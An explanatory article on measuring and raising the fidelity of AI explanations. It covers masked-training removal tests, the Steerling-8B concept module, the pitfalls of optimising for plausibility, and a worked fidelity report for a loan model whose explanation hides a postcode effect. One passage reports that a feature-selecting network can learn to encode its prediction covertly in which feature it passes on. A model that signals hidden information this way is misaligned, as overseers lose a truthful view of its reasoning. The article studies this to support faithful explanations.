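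To detect an unfaithful explanation, a user needs evidence about the model from outside the explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with the six law students who hadn't taken part in the main test. These students could ask the explanation software for different views of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the 9.1% who trusted it among students shown its actual rules. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, and the students could already suspect race and gender because they had named both as features to leave out. A loan applicant who has never thought of her postcode as a possible reason for a decision wouldn't know to ask about it.

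## Raising fidelity and reporting what an explanation leaves out

An applicant who doesn't suspect that her postcode affected a decision depends on the developer to tell her. To raise fidelity, the developer can look for a better explanation of the existing model, train the model so that removal tests work properly on it, or build a model that computes its outputs from the quantities its explanations report. Explanations from all three approaches leave something out, so the developer also has to report what they omit and how faithful they are.

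### Improving the explanation of a fixed model

The simplest way to raise fidelity is to give the explanation more features, or terms for combinations of features. For the loan model $0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.4bc$, a linear fit became exact once it had a term for having both a clean payment record ($b$) and a favoured postcode ($c$). The model doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy. But a form with 20 fields has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, too many for anyone to read in an explanation, so the developer has to search for the few combinations that matter and show only those.

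Yeh and colleagues proposed smoothing, which averages an explanation over many altered copies of the input. Their aim was to lower sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity is not enough by itself, because an explanation that never changes has no sensitivity but describes nothing. They showed that the right amount of averaging can lower both sensitivity and infidelity.

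Whether smoothing helps depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. If the loan formula also applies between 0 and 1, averaging its gradients over that range gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values for (1,1,1). These averages have lower infidelity than the plain gradients over all seven possible removals, but higher infidelity over removals of a single feature. So the smoothed explanation is worse for an applicant who only wants to know what would happen if she moved house.

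### Training a model for valid removal tests

A network may behave strangely when a tester blanks out part of its input, and a better explanation doesn't fix that. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue for solving this problem during training. In their view, researchers keep proposing explanation methods for finished models and then debunking them. They also see few successes among models designed to be readable, partly because the designers often constrain only part of the network. They propose keeping a general-purpose architecture but training it on partial inputs, so that developers can measure fidelity on the same model people use.

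Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa, a text network that learns by filling in words hidden behind a marker called a mask. Training such networks usually involves masking only 12% or 15% of words, while a removal test can mask all of them. When the researchers trained RoBERTa for a task, they left half of each batch of examples intact to preserve its normal performance. In each of the other examples, they masked a random share of the words, from 0 to 100%.

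Their fidelity test then works as follows:

1. Mask the words that the explanation ranks highest, for example the top tenth.
2. Compute the explanation again for the masked text and mask the next tenth.
3. Continue until no words are left, recording the model's performance at each step.
4. Compare the results with those from masking random words. The explanation counts as faithful only if performance is lower.

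Recomputing the explanation matters when two words carry the same information, because one may become important only after the other is removed. At every step, a statistical test compares the network's internal numbers with those it produces on randomly masked texts. The test can reveal that an input is unfamiliar to the network, but passing it doesn't prove that the input is familiar.

Madsen and colleagues tried the method on 16 datasets with nine ways of scoring words. Explanations that rely on masking became consistently more faithful and generally did better than gradients. Because the test takes little compute, a program can search for the explanation that scores best on it. Independent evidence for that explanation has to come from a different test, since the search chose it for its score on this one.

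The advantage of this approach over F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes a separate copy for testing, is that it tests the model in use. But the developer has to control the training, and a valid test doesn't guarantee that any explanation will pass it.

The training also doesn't determine which baseline is right. Suppose the lender retrains its model to estimate scores when fields are missing, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. For a high earner with a clean record and no recorded postcode, the best estimate is 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4, so the lender approves. Masking the applicant's postcode therefore leaves the decision unchanged, although moving to an unfavoured postcode would lead to refusal. Both results are correct, but only the second is useful to someone thinking of moving.

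Training a second network to produce the explanations is riskier. In some systems, one network chooses which features to pass on and another makes the prediction from those features alone. According to Madsen and colleagues, Jethani and colleagues found that the first network often learns to encode the prediction in its choice of features. For example, it could pass on only the income field for every approval and only the payment field for every refusal. The second network could then ignore the values and infer the decision from which field it received. The selected field would always be enough to reproduce the output, but it wouldn't show what about the applicant led to the decision. Training the two networks separately avoids this.

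### Building the explanation into the model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model made by the company Guide Labs. Andreas Madsen is the first author of this paper and the two just discussed, so the three papers don't independently support one another.

The Guide Labs team defines fidelity by two conditions, which apply to a stated set of changes to the input or to the model's internal numbers. **Agreement** means that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of each change before anyone runs the changed model. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the score of output word $y$ and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the predicted change, then

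$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \leq \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the permitted error. **Validity** means that training has prepared the model for such changes. Masking a word is valid if the model trained on masked text, and changing an internal number is valid if the new value stays within the range seen in training.

To meet the validity condition for words, the team trained Steerling-8B to fill in masked words in blocks instead of predicting one next word at a time. To meet the agreement condition, they added a **concept module** just before the output. A concept here is a topic or style with a name, and the library contains about 33,700 of them. The module replaces the network's final list of numbers with a sum of three parts:

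$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from the named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ comes from further concepts that the model learned without names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts don't capture. The last step of the model is linear, so the score of each possible output word splits exactly into the same parts:

$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

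where $W_y$ is the list of weights for word $y$, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Unlike an attribution graph, this explanation doesn't depend on a copy, because the model uses these concepts to produce its output.

The split is exact only for the last step. The earlier layers, which determine how active each concept is, are as hard to read as those of any other network. The Guide Labs team acknowledges this and claims only that the model can explain certain things about its outputs. Madsen and colleagues had criticised the same weakness in other readable designs two years earlier.

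A concept's name can also be wrong or incomplete even when its contribution is exact. The paper calls this **concept leakage** and gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Suppose a lender's model had an internal unit that was active only for applicants with a clean record and a favoured postcode, and the developers named it "good payer". The unit's contribution of 0.4 would be exact, but the letter would again leave out the postcode.

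Explanations in terms of input words are less reliable. The paper defines a word's importance as the change in score when a mask replaces the word, but Steerling-8B estimates it with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The path from mask to word passes through blends of the two, which training on masked text doesn't include. The estimate also isn't guaranteed to equal the change in score. On the loan model, integrated gradients assign 0.3 to the payment record, but removing it alone lowers the score by 0.5.

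### What Steerling-8B achieved

The team trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to its output scores. That figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it doesn't show how much a reader could understand. For example, if named concepts contributed 10%, unnamed concepts 80% and the residual 10%, the figure would be 90%, but a reader could understand only the 10% from named concepts. Removing the residual would raise the figure to 100% by construction, but the team kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

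They also checked whether each named concept promotes words that match its name. A language model rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. In a separate study, people rated how well names for 34 concepts fit words typical of the passages labelled with those concepts. They gave the library's names 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The second study is good evidence that the names suit the passages, but it doesn't test whether the concepts inside the model carry the same meaning.

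Changing a concept is a more direct test. After the main training run, the team strengthened 72 randomly chosen concepts one at a time while the model wrote. A judge scored how strongly each concept appeared in the text at 1.07 out of 2, compared with 0.91 when the team asked for it in the prompt. But writing quality scored 0.97 out of 2, compared with 1.59 for prompting. Some less common concepts, roughly a third, never became active however much the team strengthened them. The team concluded that training hadn't prepared the model for such changes, which fails their own validity condition, and they added these changes to a later stage of training.

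The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the models also differed in training data and method. Better evidence comes from smaller models that the team trained with and without the module, across a 1,000-fold range of computing power. In these models, the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale, although some of the fitted trends have large statistical uncertainty.

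Masking had a clearer drawback. As the share of masked words rose towards 80% during training, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak to 0.298. In a short follow-up run, masking a random share of between 0 and 100% raised the score to 0.416, while keeping the share near 80% left it at 0.280. Models need training on masked text for removal tests to be valid, but too much of it can make them worse at their main task.

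The company produced all these results itself. An independent tester could change words and concepts in Steerling-8B, compare the effects with what its explanations predict, and report separately how much the named concepts contribute.

Most developers have less choice than Guide Labs. A hospital that buys a finished classifier can usually improve only the explanation. A team that adapts an open text network can add masking to the training it already has to do. Building the explanation into a large language model means training the model from scratch. The main training run for Steerling-8B took about 161,000 hours of computing time on A100 chips.

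### Why optimising for plausibility can lower fidelity

A developer might instead try to improve explanations by making them more like the ones people give. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) examines this practice in explainable AI (XAI). It cites a review of 181 papers that proposed explanation methods and tested them numerically. Plausibility was the most common criterion, measured in 68 of those papers.

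The paper distinguishes training the model for plausibility from training the explanation method for plausibility. If the explanation method is fixed, training can lead the model to rely on features that people also consider relevant, which may improve the model. If the model is fixed, only the explanation can change. Unless the method is also required to be faithful, it can learn to produce human-looking reasons that have nothing to do with the model's decision.

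The tie between the two best two-feature fits to the loan model shows how this lowers fidelity. If the developer breaks the tie by asking which features people expect a lender to use, they will choose income and payments over payments and postcode, and agreement with the model's decisions will drop from eight out of eight to six.

Even a faithful method can cause harm if its developer chose it for plausibility, because it may make wrong predictions more convincing. The paper compared 16 methods on a network that grades brain tumours. Methods whose heatmaps were more plausible on average also produced more plausible heatmaps for wrong predictions. The methods differed in fidelity, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same would happen among equally faithful methods.

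The paper also proves that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, explanations can't make a person and a model together more accurate than the better of the two alone. Under its assumptions, the person accepts the model's right and wrong answers at the same rate and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the model is right 80% of the time, the person 70%, and the person accepts 60% of the model's answers, their joint accuracy is 76%. The paper notes that people may combine their own judgement with the model's in more complicated ways.

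It proposes making explanations more plausible when the model is right and less plausible when it is wrong. This would help users, but it can conflict with fidelity. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of missed payments, but she would have repaid. The true explanation is plausible even though the prediction is wrong, so making it look doubtful would misrepresent the model. Giving users a separate estimate of how likely the prediction is to be wrong would avoid this.

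### What should accompany an explanation

Standard reports on explanations have a precedent. In *Saliency Cards* (2023), Boggust, Suresh and colleagues proposed a short document for every method that scores input features, because they found that users often chose methods for poor reasons such as popularity. Each card covers ten attributes, including whether the method gives the same result on every run, how much it depends on its settings, and whether it responds to changes in the model.

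A card of this kind describes a method in general. An applicant can't learn from it how faithful one explanation is to one lender's model, so the developer should add details of the particular case. The report below adds them for the lender's letter to the applicant (1,1,1), assuming the letter came from a linear fit limited to two features.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Approved for income and payment record |
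| Target | The decision to approve or refuse, with the line at 0.45 |
| Baseline | 0 for each absent feature |
| Neighbourhood | All eight kinds of applicant, weighted equally |
| Agreement with the model | 6 of 8 decisions; a rule that refuses everyone also gets 6 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.4; a random pair of features averages 0.37 |
| Agreement by subgroup | 3 of 4 inside the favoured postcode, 3 of 4 outside |
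| Omitted features | Postcode: changing it alone lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4, and the lender refuses |
| Other explanations | An anchor and an equally accurate two-feature fit both give payments and postcode |

The line on omitted features would have revealed the postcode. The agreement figure of 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because refusing everyone does just as well, and it doesn't show what is missing. The subgroup line looks reassuring because it leaves out the direction of the errors. The last line mentions the postcode, but the reader would still have to work out which explanation to believe.

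The choice of measure also affects how faithful an explanation appears. If the lender had reported comprehensiveness instead of the sufficiency gap, the letter would have looked better than chance, scoring 0.7 against an average of 0.6 for random pairs.

To fill in the line on omitted features, the developer runs the model once for each omitted feature, changing its value to a realistic alternative. If there are thousands, the report can list the features that change the decision and state how many the developer tested. Changing one feature at a time can miss those that affect the decision only in combination. For example, the applicant (0,0,0) needs both a clean payment record and a favoured postcode to get the loan. When no single change has an effect, the developer should try combinations.

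The lender should also check the features it does name. Income made no difference to this approval, so the letter shouldn't give it as a reason. A better letter would read, "Approved because of your payment record and your postcode. With a less favoured postcode, we would have refused you." The applicant needs only those two sentences, but a regulator should get the whole table.

### When to show no explanation

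The developer should withhold an explanation that does no better than a random selection of features, or that stays the same when the model's weights are replaced with random values. The developer should also withhold it if nobody can measure its fidelity for the decision in question, or if different methods give conflicting reasons and further tests can't settle which are right.

A warning beside the explanation isn't enough, since the doctors in Han and colleagues' study still relied on plausible heatmaps that came with very low fidelity scores.

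A lender that doesn't want to disclose that the postcode was decisive should not send the letter about income and payments instead. It can give the decision without a reason if the law allows. If it must give a reason and can't find a faithful one, it should use a model simple enough to read, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

Developers can still use a doubtful explanation among themselves as a hypothesis, because they can test it by rerunning the model. LIME's odd list of words for the atheism classifier was useful in this way because the researchers could check the words against the training data. The loan applicant has only the letter and cannot test the explanation it gives.
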